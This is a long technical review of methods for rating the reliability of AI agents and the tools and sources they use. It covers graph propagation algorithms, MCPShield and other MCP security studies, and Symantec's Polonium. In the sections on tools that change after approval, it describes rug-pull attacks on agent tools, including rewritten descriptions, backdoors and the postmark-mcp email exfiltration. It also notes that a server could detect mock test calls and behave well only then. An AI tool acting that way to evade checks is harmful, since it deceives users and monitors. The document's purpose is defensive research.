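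Knowledge-Based Trust scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. The researchers manually checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Twelve of the other 15 had scored well mainly by stating trivial facts, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank (Google's measure of importance based on links) above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, and all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. This is good evidence that accuracy and popularity differ. But the manual check covered only sites with high scores, so we don't know how many accurate sites got low ones.

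Using some outside knowledge reduced error more than improving the model did. Separating the two kinds of error cut the average squared error in judging facts from 0.131 to 0.105. Keeping the simpler model but setting its starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of known facts, cut it to 0.063. Freebase also supplied many of the correct answers for the test, so the gain from using it may be overstated.

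Another practical problem was that 74% of pages yielded fewer than five statements. The researchers pooled such pages with others from the same website, which is a reasonable way to score a page with little history. They did not solve the problem of copying between sources, and noted that nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of sources.

Sources can also share errors without copying each other, and AI models often do. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when models estimated quantities.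 The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases.

This is also a problem for Cairn if most of its raters are AI models. Ten honest raters that misjudge a tool in the same way are not much better than one. Using models from different developers might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared substantially more errors, while the study of quantity estimates could not detect a difference between models of the same family and models of different families.

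Truth discovery also needs several sources that address the same question. If a preprint from the agent's aggregator is the only source for a new material's properties, the operator could start with a score based on the type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each document a starting reliability based on its type and adjusts it using feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) raises or lowers each source's score based on users' feedback on the answers that source contributed to. In its experiments, the model sometimes answered without using any of the retrieved documents, and feedback on such an answer is not evidence about the documents.

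### Tools that change after approval

A tool's score is only useful if the tool hasn't changed since people rated it. *ETDI* (2025) explains that software connecting agents to MCP servers can miss a change because, once the user has approved a tool, it typically doesn't recheck the tool's full definition before each call. If the name and version stay the same, nothing triggers a new approval request. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that admitting a server means admitting every tool it lists, including any it adds or alters later.

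A malicious change of this kind is called a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways to do it. The developer can rewrite the description, redirect calls to another machine or add a backdoor while leaving the interface alone. An attacker can also compromise software the tool depends on, in which case the developer may be innocent.

One real case involved a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, somebody impersonated the company, built up trust over 15 versions and then added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. The Hacker News' *first malicious mcp server found* (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025. Ratings would probably not have caught this, because copying an email doesn't stop it from arriving, and agents could have kept giving the tool perfect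 ratings.

MCP servers often change between versions, though most changes are presumably harmless. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses. 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that their identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed, and 370 servers had moved to a different host. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning. Size may explain part of this difference, since larger programs gave the scanner more to flag. Only 56% of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were correct.

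Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of registry entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. The two results are closer than they look because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, Kraishan's figure is about 21%, close to Bharti's 19% after 89 days.

Neither study could measure how the tools changed between versions, since the registry doesn't record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of its servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

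The operator could attach each rating to a hash of the tool's definition and lower her confidence in the old ratings when the hash changes. Bharti recommends a similar trigger for repeating security checks. Rechecking the servers that have changed most in the past works poorly. With a budget to recheck 5% of servers, this method found only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any history of such changes. But the hash stays the same if only the tool's code changes, and detecting that requires watching what the tool does.

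### MCPShield's checks before, during and after a call

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, propose a layer between the agent and its MCP servers that does this in three stages.

Before the first real call, MCPShield sends the server made-up inputs that contain no user data. A language model judges whether each result fits the tool's description. If too many don't, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model judges the server on all the results together. The test inputs carry a flag marking them as mock calls. This seems risky because a malicious server that could read the flag could behave well only during the tests.

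During a real call, the tool runs in a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses it can use. If the tool tries to use any others, MCPShield blocks the attempt and rejects the call. MCPShield also records what the tool does within those limits, and a language model reviews the record for suspicious behaviour.

After a number of calls, MCPShield has a baseline of how the server normally behaves. It then periodically compares recent calls with this baseline and rejects the server if the difference is too large. Users can also share descriptions of malicious servers with one another.

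The researchers tested six language models against 76 malicious servers. On average, agents avoided harm in 10.05% of cases without MCPShield and 95.30% with it. For rug pulls, the figure rose from 0% for every model to between 78.5% and 97.5%. With five of the six models, the restricted environment caught more rug pulls than the initial test did. This is expected, because a tool that becomes malicious later may be harmless at first.

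False alarms are a more serious weakness than the paper suggests. MCPShield wrongly flagged 2.35% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini, but 18.82% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 29.41% with Qwen3-235B. If 1% of servers are malicious and MCPShield catches 95% of them, about 29% of the servers it rejects would be malicious at GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rate, but only about 3% at Qwen's. The operator therefore shouldn't treat a single rejection as proof that a tool is bad, let alone hold it against every agent that has used the tool.

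The tests also covered only servers that users run themselves. When a tool runs on someone else's machine, MCPShield normally can't monitor which files it opens or where it sends data. Even a local tool can do harm within its permissions. An email tool has to be able to send email, so limits on files and network addresses might not have stopped postmark-mcp from adding a hidden recipient. Catching that would depend on the language model detecting the extra address in the record.

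## Passing scores between agents and resources by averaging

Ratings and comparisons of claims leave much of the contact graph unscored. Propagation fills the gaps by computing a node's score from those of the nodes linked to it, usually in repeated rounds. It can start from seeds, which are nodes whose scores come from outside knowledge. As seeds, the database's operator might give a good score to an archive her own staff have audited and a bad score to the malicious version of postmark-mcp.

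### A worked example with three agents

Suppose agent A uses resources R1 and R2, agent B uses R2 and R3, and agent C uses R3 and R4. The operator knows that R1 is reliable and R4 is malicious, so she fixes their scores at 1 and 0. She starts R2 and R3, which she knows nothing about, at 0.5. Every node except R1 and R4 then takes the mean of its neighbours' scores.

In the first round, A gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, B gets (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 and C gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. Averaging these new scores then gives R2 a score of (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625 and R3 a score of (0.5 + 0.25)/2 = 0.375. The second round repeats both steps.

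| | R1 | A | R2 | B | R3 | C | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | | 0.5 | | 0.5 | | 0 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 0.344 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0 |

Each final score is the chance of reaching R1 before R4 when following links at random from that agent or resource. For A, this chance is five in six. The score therefore measures how close A is to the good seed compared with the bad one. It is evidence of A's reliability only if the reciprocal assumption holds.

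If every node can reach a seed through some chain of links, the scores converge to the same answer whatever the starting values of R2 and R3, though poor starting values take more rounds. A group of agents and tools with no such chain settles on a meaningless average of its own starting scores.

Plain averaging fails badly if all the seeds are good. Suppose the operator didn't know that R4 was malicious and let it take the average like everything else. Every score would then rise to 1, including R4's, because R1 would be the only source of outside information. The usual remedy is to pull each score towards a neutral value:

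new score = d × (mean of neighbours) + (1 − d) × 0.5

The damping factor d is between 0 and 1. With d = 0.85 and R1 as the only seed, A gets 0.779, C gets 0.535 and R4 gets 0.530. These scores are more sensible because the operator has decent evidence about A and almost none about C or R4.

B ends at 0.5 in the original example because a good seed and a bad seed, both three links away, cancel out. A node that no seed can reach also keeps that score if every node in its group starts at 0.5. As with Cairn's ratings, the operator needs a separate measure of confidence, perhaps based on the distance to the nearest seeds.

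### HITS measures prominence

HITS, an older algorithm for web search, similarly passes scores back and forth but uses sums instead of averages. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment*, Kleinberg gave each page two scores, one as an authority and one as a hub. A page is a good authority if good hubs link to it, and a good hub if it links to good authorities. He separated the two roles because the best pages on a topic often don't link to one another. Honda had no reason to link to Toyota's home page, for example, but many people's lists of car makers linked to both companies.

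A contact graph has the same shape, with agents as hubs and resources as authorities. All scores start at 1, and each round has three steps:

1. Each resource's authority score becomes the sum of the hub scores of the agents that use it.
2. Each agent's hub score becomes the sum of the authority scores of the resources it uses.
3. The algorithm rescales each set of scores so that their squares add up to 1.

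Let M be a matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each resource, containing 1 where the two are linked and 0 elsewhere. The authority scores converge to the principal eigenvector of MᵀM, and the hub scores to that of MMᵀ. A principal eigenvector is a set of scores that another round would multiply by a single factor, the largest factor for which this is possible. Kleinberg's proof assumes that this factor is strictly larger than the next largest. In his experiments, 20 rounds were almost always enough for the top five to ten pages to stabilize.

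HITS has no seeds, so it can't take into account that R1 is reliable and R4 malicious. In the example, it gives both 0.27, while R2 and R3 get 0.65. A and C get 0.50, and B gets the highest agent score, 0.71, because each of its resources has two users. In the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' lecture slides *HITS*, good authorities correspond roughly to pages with many incoming links and good hubs to pages with many outgoing links, neither of which measures reliability.

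Prominence is also easy to manufacture. Suppose two new agents both call the same two new tools and nothing else. Later rounds each multiply the new group's scores by 4 and the original example's scores by about 3.4 before rescaling. After enough rounds, A, B, C and their four resources have scores close to zero, although nothing about them has changed.

Kleinberg knew that many links, such as navigation links and paid advertisements, have nothing to do with quality. He removed links between pages of the same domain and suggested letting at most four to eight pages from one domain count towards any given page, though he didn't use this limit in his experiments. A similar limit per operator would make sense in a contact graph. He also ran HITS on a small set of pages related to a query. For "java", the pages with the most incoming links included advertisements for Caribbean holidays, and HITS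 replaced them with pages about the programming language. This shows that HITS can find pages that are central to a topic, but not that those pages are accurate.

### PageRank, TrustRank and EigenTrust

PageRank uses one score per page. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to:

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages q links to, and N is the total number of pages. The factor α, typically 0.85, is the share of the score that travels along links. The rest is divided equally among all pages. Any difference between two sets of starting scores shrinks each round to at most α times its previous size, so when α is 0.85, at most about 4% of it remains after 20 rounds.

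The seeded version replaces 1/N with a number d(p) that is positive only for seeds and adds up to 1 across them. All the score in the graph then comes from the seeds, and a page gets a score only if a chain of links leads to it from a seed. In each round, the seeds receive a fixed supply of score and pass it on, whereas R1 in the worked example kept a fixed score.

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used this version to separate honest websites from spam. They worked with 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. To find seeds that led to many other sites, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed and took the top 25,000 sites. Many of these were spam, because spammers had copied an entire web directory to make their sites look like useful hubs. The researchers dropped every site that no major directory listed, which left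 about 7,900, then inspected the top 1,250 by hand and chose 178 as seeds. Each seed had to be free of spam and belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university, a government body or a company.

The researchers then split the sites into 20 groups by PageRank and sampled 50 from each. Of the 1,000 sampled sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. Almost none of the spam was in the top five groups by TrustRank, but in the PageRank ordering nearly 20% of the second group was spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. The result is impressive for 178 seeds, though Gyöngyi judged the sampled sites himself. Any site that wasn't spam also counted as "good", including 13 that existed to receive advertising clicks and had no useful content, so the result doesn't show that TrustRank can find accurate sources.

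In a contact graph, a seed that every agent uses, such as the shared code sandbox, would reach the whole graph but wouldn't help tell agents apart. A better seed would be used by many agents, but not all, and would lead to agents and tools the operator knows little about.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, starts from experience instead of links. Let s_ij be the number of satisfactory dealings that peer i has had with peer j, minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust sets negative values to zero and divides by the total for peer i:

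c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Each peer's score is then

t_j = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij × t_i + a × p_j

where p_j is positive only for peers that the network's designers trust in advance, and a is the weight of that advance trust. Every peer has one unit of trust to distribute, and its opinion counts in proportion to its own score. The pre-trusted peers act as seeds, and an a above zero guarantees convergence just as damping does in PageRank.

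Dividing by the total stops a peer from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also discards information. A peer whose only dealing was barely satisfactory gives all its trust to that one partner. The final scores are also shares of a fixed total, so in a network of 10,000 peers the average score is 0.0001 even if every peer is excellent. The operator can use these scores to choose between peers, but not to estimate how often an agent will succeed.

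Such formulas are easy to apply in the wrong direction. *The Trust Fabric* (Balija, Singal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant of PageRank for AI agents. As printed, the formula gives each agent a weighted average of the scores of the agents it trusts, instead of a score from the agents that trust it. An agent could improve its score just by declaring trust in others with good reputations.

### Rules for two-sided graphs

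In a contact graph, every link runs from an agent to a resource. PageRank would send score to the resources, where it would stop, so agents would never gain anything from what they use. Co-HITS and BiRank, two algorithms for two-sided graphs, pass scores both ways. Here are BiRank's rules in terms of agents and resources:

- agent's score = α × Σ [w / √(D_a × D_r)] × resource's score + (1 − α) × agent's prior score
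- resource's score = β × Σ [w / √(D_a × D_r)] × agent's score + (1 − β) × resource's prior score

Each sum covers the node's links, where w is the weight of a link and D_a and D_r are the total weights of the agent's and the resource's links. Like seeds, the priors supply outside knowledge, but the graph can move a node's score away from its prior. α and β set how much each side depends on the graph. If both are below 1, the scores converge to the same result whatever their starting values.

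Co-HITS has the same form, but a node divides its score among its neighbours as in PageRank. This small difference in what each rule divides by has a large effect. Suppose that an agent uses either one resource or four, that each resource has a score of 0.9 and 100 users, and that all links have equal weight. Leaving out priors and rescaling, the agent's scores are:

| Rule | Contribution of a resource with score s | One resource | Four resources |
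|---|---|---|---|
| HITS | s | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Co-HITS | s / D_r | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| BiRank | s / √(D_a × D_r) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Plain averaging | s / D_a | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Using four times as many resources of the same quality quadruples an agent's score under HITS and Co-HITS and doubles it under BiRank. Only plain averaging leaves it unchanged. Averaging is therefore the best of these rules for an operator who wants to estimate reliability, while the others suit ranking nodes by importance better. But averaging has weaknesses. It gives an agent the same score for using one good resource as for using four, and C could raise its score just by calling R1.

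### Why distrust can't travel the same way as trust

TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones, so a link from a good page is evidence in favour of its target. Gyöngyi and colleagues point out that spam pages often link to good pages too, sometimes to attract visitors and sometimes to look like useful hubs, so a link from a bad page is little evidence about its target either way. If a method passes distrust along links at all, it should pass it backwards, from a bad page to the pages that link to it.

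The same reasoning applies to a contact graph. Choosing a malicious tool is some evidence against an agent, but a fraudulent agent's use of PubMed is no reason to doubt PubMed.

Averaging ignores these differences. In the worked example, R4 is malicious, which lowers C's score, and C's low score then lowers R3's to 0.333. The first step is reasonable, but the second treats a bad agent's contact with a tool as evidence against the tool. Averaging also raises A's score because A uses R1, an inference that was very weak in the invented log of 1,000 contacts. A rule that accounted for the direction of the evidence would lower C's score, raise A's slightly and leave R2, B and R3 near 0.5.

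Representing distrust as a negative score causes another problem. If the operator multiplies scores along each link, two negatives make a positive, so a scam agent that gave an honest rival a bad rating would improve the rival's score. EigenTrust avoids this by setting negative experience to zero, but a peer that has received fifty bad files from a source then treats that source like a stranger.

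*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) takes a middle course. Moderators' flags subtract from an agent's score, weighted by the severity of the complaint and the reputation of whoever made it. The algorithm resets negative scores to zero. Convergence requires α(1 + β) < 1, where β is the overall strength of the flags. With α = 0.85 and β = 0.15, the product is about 0.98, which leaves little room to make the flags stronger. In a test where all the flags were correct by construction, severe flags against two malicious agents cut their scores by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of legitimate agents unchanged.

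### How far a score should travel

Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate the effect of distance with an invented web of four good pages and three bad ones. An expert checks three pages and finds two good and one bad. If the algorithm counts every page within one link of those two good pages as good, it finds three of the four good pages with no mistakes. Within two links, it finds all four, again with no mistakes. At three links, it follows a link that a spammer got onto a good page by trickery, and one of the five pages it counts as good is bad.

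"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" describes two ways to make trust fade gradually instead of stopping at a fixed distance. One multiplies trust by a factor below 1 at each link. The other divides a page's trust among its links, on the assumption that people take less care over each link when a page has hundreds. TrustRank uses both. The assumption about care seems doubtful for agents, which may use many tools just because their tasks have many steps.

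A simple calculation gives some idea of how quickly trust should fade in a contact graph. Suppose half of all agents and resources are reliable, and an agent and a resource that it uses are alike 80% of the time. If each node depends only on the one before it, the chance that a node is like the seed falls as follows:

| Links from the seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being like the seed | 80% | 68% | 61% | 56% |

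A single chain of four links is not much better than a coin toss, though several independent chains to the same node can together provide stronger evidence. Two agents that share a tool are two links apart, so four links cover only two steps from agent to agent.

This calculation multiplies each probability's distance from 50% by 0.6 at each link. The usual PageRank factor of 0.85 would be right only if neighbours were alike 92.5% of the time, which seems optimistic for agents and the tools they call. The operator could start with a factor of about 0.6 and ignore seeds more than three links away, then adjust the factor and the cutoff by hiding some seeds and checking how well the others predict them. Belief propagation, which works with probabilities instead of averages, can use these agreement rates directly.

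### Systems that link agents to other agents

Several recent systems apply these ideas to reputation. *Agent Quality Graph* and TrustFlow link AI agents to the agents they call or give work to. RepuLink links participants that rate and endorse one another, and its tests use human traders. None of the three has tools or data sources as nodes.

#### The Agent Quality Graph draft

*Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) describes a protocol for scoring agents by the work that other agents delegate to them. It is an Internet-Draft from May 2026, a working document that expires after six months unless renewed, and it reports no tests. Each delegation produces a record of the task and its outcome. A success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5, a timeout as −0.2 and a failure as −0.5. These values halve every 90 days, and their sum is the weight of the link from the delegating agent to the agent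 that did the work. A version of PageRank with a damping factor of 0.85 then uses the links to compute separate scores for each category of task.

Including outcomes improves on counting links, but the weights reward volume more than reliability. An agent that fails half of 100 recent jobs gets a link weight of 50 − 25 = 25, while one that completes all of its 20 jobs gets only 20. Extra jobs raise an agent's weight as long as it completes more than a third of them. The record can also include a quality score, but the formula doesn't use it.

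The scoring formula is unclear. It multiplies an agent's score by a "normalized" link weight and then divides by the number of agents it delegates to. If "normalized" means that an agent's weights add up to 1, this splits the score twice. An agent that delegates equally to ten others would give each of them a hundredth of its score instead of a tenth. Finally, the protocol rescales all the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The top agent therefore scores 1 even if every agent in the graph is poor.

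#### TrustFlow's topic-specific scores

TrustFlow, from March 2026, gives each agent a list of 384 numbers instead of a single score. These are coordinates in an embedding space, in which texts with similar meanings lie in similar directions. The direction of an agent's list represents its field, and the length represents how much reputation it has. In each round, agent j's list becomes

R(j) = α × Σ w(i→j) × f(R(i), e_ij) + (1 − α) × T(j) + C(j)

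Here w(i→j) is the share of agent i's outgoing weight that goes to j, and e_ij represents the content of their interaction. The function f determines how much of i's reputation is relevant to that interaction. One version passes on only the part of i's reputation that points in the direction of e_ij, so a medical agent that hires a programmer passes on little of its medical reputation. T(j) comes from j's own public content, and C(j) adds outside evidence such as endorsements.

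Seliuchenko tested this on 50 agents in eight fields. The graph had 70 links with known content and 612 without. For those 612, the algorithm estimated the topic from the two agents' profiles and gave the link less weight. Ten search queries each returned five agents, and Seliuchenko measured the share whose field matched the query. The version of f described above scored 78%. The highest score, 98%, came from another version on a graph of 156 links, all with known content, and included agents whose secondary field matched. Counting only main fields, that version scored 88% on the same graph and 62% on the graph with 682 links.

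Ten queries with five results each make 50 results, so each agent changes the score by two percentage points. More importantly, the measure counts any agent in the right field as correct, so a medical agent that gives terrible advice is a correct answer to a medical query. Precision even rose by two points when five finance agents called one another to inflate their scores. The prior T(j) already contains the agent's field, so much of the precision may come from the agents' descriptions of themselves rather than from propagation. Seliuchenko reports no comparison with PageRank or with a search of the descriptions alone.

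Keeping topics apart is still a good idea, and it would probably work for resources too. Contact with a chemistry database may be evidence of an agent's skill in chemistry but not in legal research. But contact logs often omit the content of calls to protect privacy, so most links in a pooled log would resemble TrustFlow's 612.

#### RepuLink's penalties and rewards for endorsers

*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) presents RepuLink, which links participants in two layers: ratings they give each other after dealing together, and endorsements, in which one participant vouches for another. Scores pass forward along both layers. RepuLink sets negative ratings to zero in this forward step, much as EigenTrust does, but counts them elsewhere. When a participant behaves badly, its endorsers lose reputation, their endorsers lose somewhat less,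 and so on back along the chain. Rewards for good behaviour pass back in the same way.

For a participant with total negative feedback N, the penalty signal is 1 − e^(−βN), where β sets the sensitivity. An endorser k steps back receives this signal multiplied by γᵏ and by the strength of the endorsements in between. γ is below 1, so the penalties add up to a finite total. The reward signal is 1 − e^(−λP), where P is total positive feedback. Both signals depend on totals instead of proportions, and both level off at 1. If a very busy participant has some feedback of each kind, the penalty and reward to its endorsers therefore almost cancel out, whatever the participant's success rate.

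The researchers tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites, Bitcoin OTC (5,881 traders and 35,592 ratings) and Bitcoin Alpha (3,783 traders and 24,186 ratings). Neither dataset includes endorsements, so they simulated these with trust links from Epinions, a consumer review site. They compared RepuLink with PageRank, EigenTrust, PowerTrust, AbsoluteTrust and ShapleyTrust. The table shows the AUC, the chance that a high-reputation trader ranks above a low-reputation one (0.5 for guessing).

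| Dataset | Data used | Best rival | RepuLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin OTC | Ratings | 0.75 (EigenTrust) | 0.83 |
| Bitcoin Alpha | Ratings | 0.74 (PageRank) | 0.84 |
| Bitcoin OTC | Ratings and endorsements | 0.73 (ShapleyTrust) | 0.81 |
| Bitcoin Alpha | Ratings and endorsements | 0.77 (PageRank) | 0.85 |

These leads are large, but the labels for high and low reputation came from the same ratings and endorsements that the algorithms used. The test therefore measures how well each algorithm reproduces a simpler summary of its own input, not whether it identifies honest traders. The results also don't show that sending penalties backwards helps, because RepuLink's lead is about as large with ratings alone, when there are presumably no endorsements for penalties to follow. The researchers switched penalties and rewards on and off separately, but reported only how the ranks moved, not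 whether the new ranks were more accurate.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the effect of the backward step. Three participants, B, D and E, each had a 60% chance of getting a positive rating. B endorsed a participant that behaved well, D endorsed one that behaved badly, and E endorsed nobody. B's displayed score rose to about 0.87, while D's fell to about 0.60. Since B and D had the same chance of a positive rating, the gap between their scores is an error if the scores are meant to estimate their own behavior. Holding D responsible for a bad recommendation may still be fair, and it gives people a reason to endorse carefully.

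RepuLink has no seeds. It starts every participant with equal standing, and newcomers get their first scores from whoever endorses them. In a demonstration of the software, *RepuLink* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026), two people open new accounts and rate and endorse each other, and each immediately gets a score based on the other's endorsement. One person with two accounts could do the same. In seeded PageRank, the pair would get nothing until a chain of links from a seed reached one of them.

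### Adapting these systems to tools and sources

The Agent Quality Graph would need little change to score resources, since agents could record the outcome of each tool call as they would a delegation. Scoring the agents that made the calls would need an entirely new rule, because tools don't rate agents.

RepuLink comes closest to such a rule because it passes penalties backwards, from a participant that misbehaved to those that vouched for it. In a contact graph, discovering that R4 is malicious would lower C's score without changing R3's. The penalty should apply only to tools that the agent or its operator chose and relied on. It should also depend on timing, so that an agent is penalized for continuing to use postmark-mcp after the public warning, but not for using it before the malicious version appeared.

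RepuLink's penalties suit a contact graph, but its backward rewards would be a mistake there, because almost any agent can call a good tool. Unfortunately, in Wu and Konstantinidis's own comparison, the rewards caused most of the changes in rank, and the penalties left most participants about where they were.

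## Inferring reliability with belief propagation

Averaging gives an agent the same score whether it uses one good resource or four. Belief propagation, a standard method for estimating probabilities on a graph, accumulates evidence that agrees, so four good resources raise the score more than one does. The security company Symantec ran the method's largest documented trial on a two-sided graph, using it to look for malware on 48 million computers.

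### Priors, potentials, messages and beliefs

The method assumes that each agent or resource is either reliable or unreliable, and estimates the probability of each. It uses four quantities:

- The **prior** is the probability that a node is reliable before considering its links. A seed's prior is close to 0 or 1, and an unknown node's is often 0.5.
- The **link potential** describes how strongly the states of two linked nodes go together. In the simplest version it is a single number p, the chance that linked nodes are alike.
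- A **message** travels along a link. It is the probability that the receiving node is reliable, judging only by the evidence on the sender's side.
- The **belief** is the final estimate. To get it, multiply the node's prior by all its incoming messages, do the same with the probabilities of being unreliable, and rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.

With a single agreement rate, the message from node i to node j is

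b × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

where b is the probability that i is reliable, given its prior and the messages from all its neighbours except j. Leaving j out stops a node's own score from coming straight back to it as new evidence.

In the earlier chain R1–A–R2–B–R3–C–R4, R1 is reliable, R4 is malicious and every other prior is 0.5. If p is 80%, R1 sends A a message of 0.8, and A sends R2 a message of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The evidence from R4 passes through C, R3 and B and reaches R2 as a message of 0.435. R2's belief is therefore (0.68 × 0.435) / (0.68 × 0.435 + 0.32 × 0.565) = 0.62.

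| | A | R2 | B | R3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Belief propagation | 0.774 | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.379 | 0.226 |

Both methods rank the nodes in the same order. But unlike the averages, the beliefs are probabilities of being reliable, provided 80% is the right agreement rate.

The methods differ more when a node has several neighbours that agree. Suppose an agent uses one resource with a belief of 0.9. Averaging gives the agent 0.9, but belief propagation gives it 0.74, because linked nodes are alike only 80% of the time. With four such resources, averaging still gives 0.9, but belief propagation gives 0.985. Each message multiplies the agent's odds of being reliable (the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't) by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8.

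The link potential can also treat good and bad contacts differently. In the invented log of 1,000 contacts, 99% of reliable agents' contacts were with reliable resources, compared with 90% of unreliable agents' contacts. A potential based on these figures multiplies an agent's odds of being reliable by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 for each reliable resource and by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 for each unreliable one, so it takes about 24 good contacts to make up for one bad one. If the chain of agents starts with the log's overall reliability rates of 10% for agents and 91% for resources, A rises only to 10.9% and C falls to 1.1%, while B, R2 and R3 each move by less than a percentage point. Distrust should spread more strongly than trust, as it does here, and plain averaging can't produce that difference. However, the database's operator would need agents and tools with known reliability to estimate the real figures.

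### Evidence that travels in circles

Belief propagation gives exact probabilities on a chain, but contact graphs are full of loops, since any two agents that share two tools form one. Suppose one of those agents has a prior of 0.8, nothing is known about the other agent or the tools, and p is again 80%. The correct belief for the first agent is still 0.8, because the graph contains no other evidence. But belief propagation passes that agent's prior around the loop in both directions and counts it as new evidence when it returns, which raises the belief to 0.85.

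*Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues, 2014) explains that there is no known exact guarantee that belief propagation will settle on an answer in graphs with loops. It proposes an approximation with such a guarantee, which replaces the repeated multiplication with a set of linear equations. A second version uses each link at most once, so a node's label depends only on its nearest labelled neighbours. *The Linearization of Belief Propagation on Pairwise Markov Random Fields* (Gatterbauer, 2015) reports experiments on artificial graphs in which a linear version was far faster than the original and, when link potentials were weak, about as accurate.

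### Polonium

*Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes Symantec's system for finding malware. Customers had volunteered data about the programs on their machines, and the researchers used the records from 2007 to early 2010 to build a graph of 48 million machines and 903 million files. Each of its 37 billion links connected a file to a machine that had it.

Known good files got a prior of 0.99 and known bad files got 0.01. An unknown file's prior depended on how many machines had it, because good software tends to be widespread. Machine priors came from Symantec's existing reputation scores, which a proprietary formula calculated from each machine's usage and behaviour. The link potential was 0.5 ± 0.001, so a good machine was only slightly more likely to have a good file than a bad one.

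The researchers hid a tenth of the files with known labels and tested whether Polonium could classify them. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of good files. The share of malware it detected depended on how many machines had the file:

| Machines with the file | Detected after round 1 | Detected after round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 48% | not reported |
| 4 or more | 84.9% | 87.1% |
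| 8 or more | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| 32 or more | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| 256 or more | 89.8% | 92.5% |

Most of the detection came from the first round, and six more rounds added only 2.2 percentage points for files on four or more machines. Polonium is therefore much better evidence for judging a file by its immediate neighbours than for repeatedly passing scores around a graph. The links explain only part of the first-round result, because the priors already included how widespread a file was. The paper gives no figure for the priors alone.

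Chau and colleagues considered 48% too low to be usable, and explained that a small error about one machine matters much more when only two or three machines have reported a file. The table also leaves out about 850 million files, 94% of the total, that only one machine had reported. A contact graph would probably have many similar cases, because niche tools may have only a few users.

Symantec deployed Polonium in August 2010. The company's security experts sampled files that users were encountering at the time and labelled them by hand. They found that Polonium raised the detection rate of Symantec's existing methods by 10 percentage points, again with 1% false positives. This is stronger evidence than the test on hidden files, which may have been easier to classify, but it is still Symantec's assessment of its own product.

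### The problem with scoring machines from their files

Standard belief propagation sends messages both ways along each link. When Chau and colleagues tried this, messages from files changed the beliefs about machines too much, and those changes then spread back and greatly altered the beliefs about files. Adjusting the link potential didn't help, and neither did dropping the assumption that good files and good machines go together.

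They used belief propagation only for the step from machines to files. To go from files to machines, they fed the files' current scores into the formula that had produced the machines' reputations, then used the recalculated reputations as priors in the next round. This version improved with each round.

Their proposed explanation is that a machine's reputation already indicated reliably whether the machine was good, and its files were a weaker indicator. The number of links may also have contributed. The average machine had about 780 files. If each file has a belief of 0.99, their messages multiply the machine's odds by about 21, even with a link potential as weak as Polonium's. A machine with a prior of 0.2 would rise to 0.84 just because it had a lot of ordinary software.

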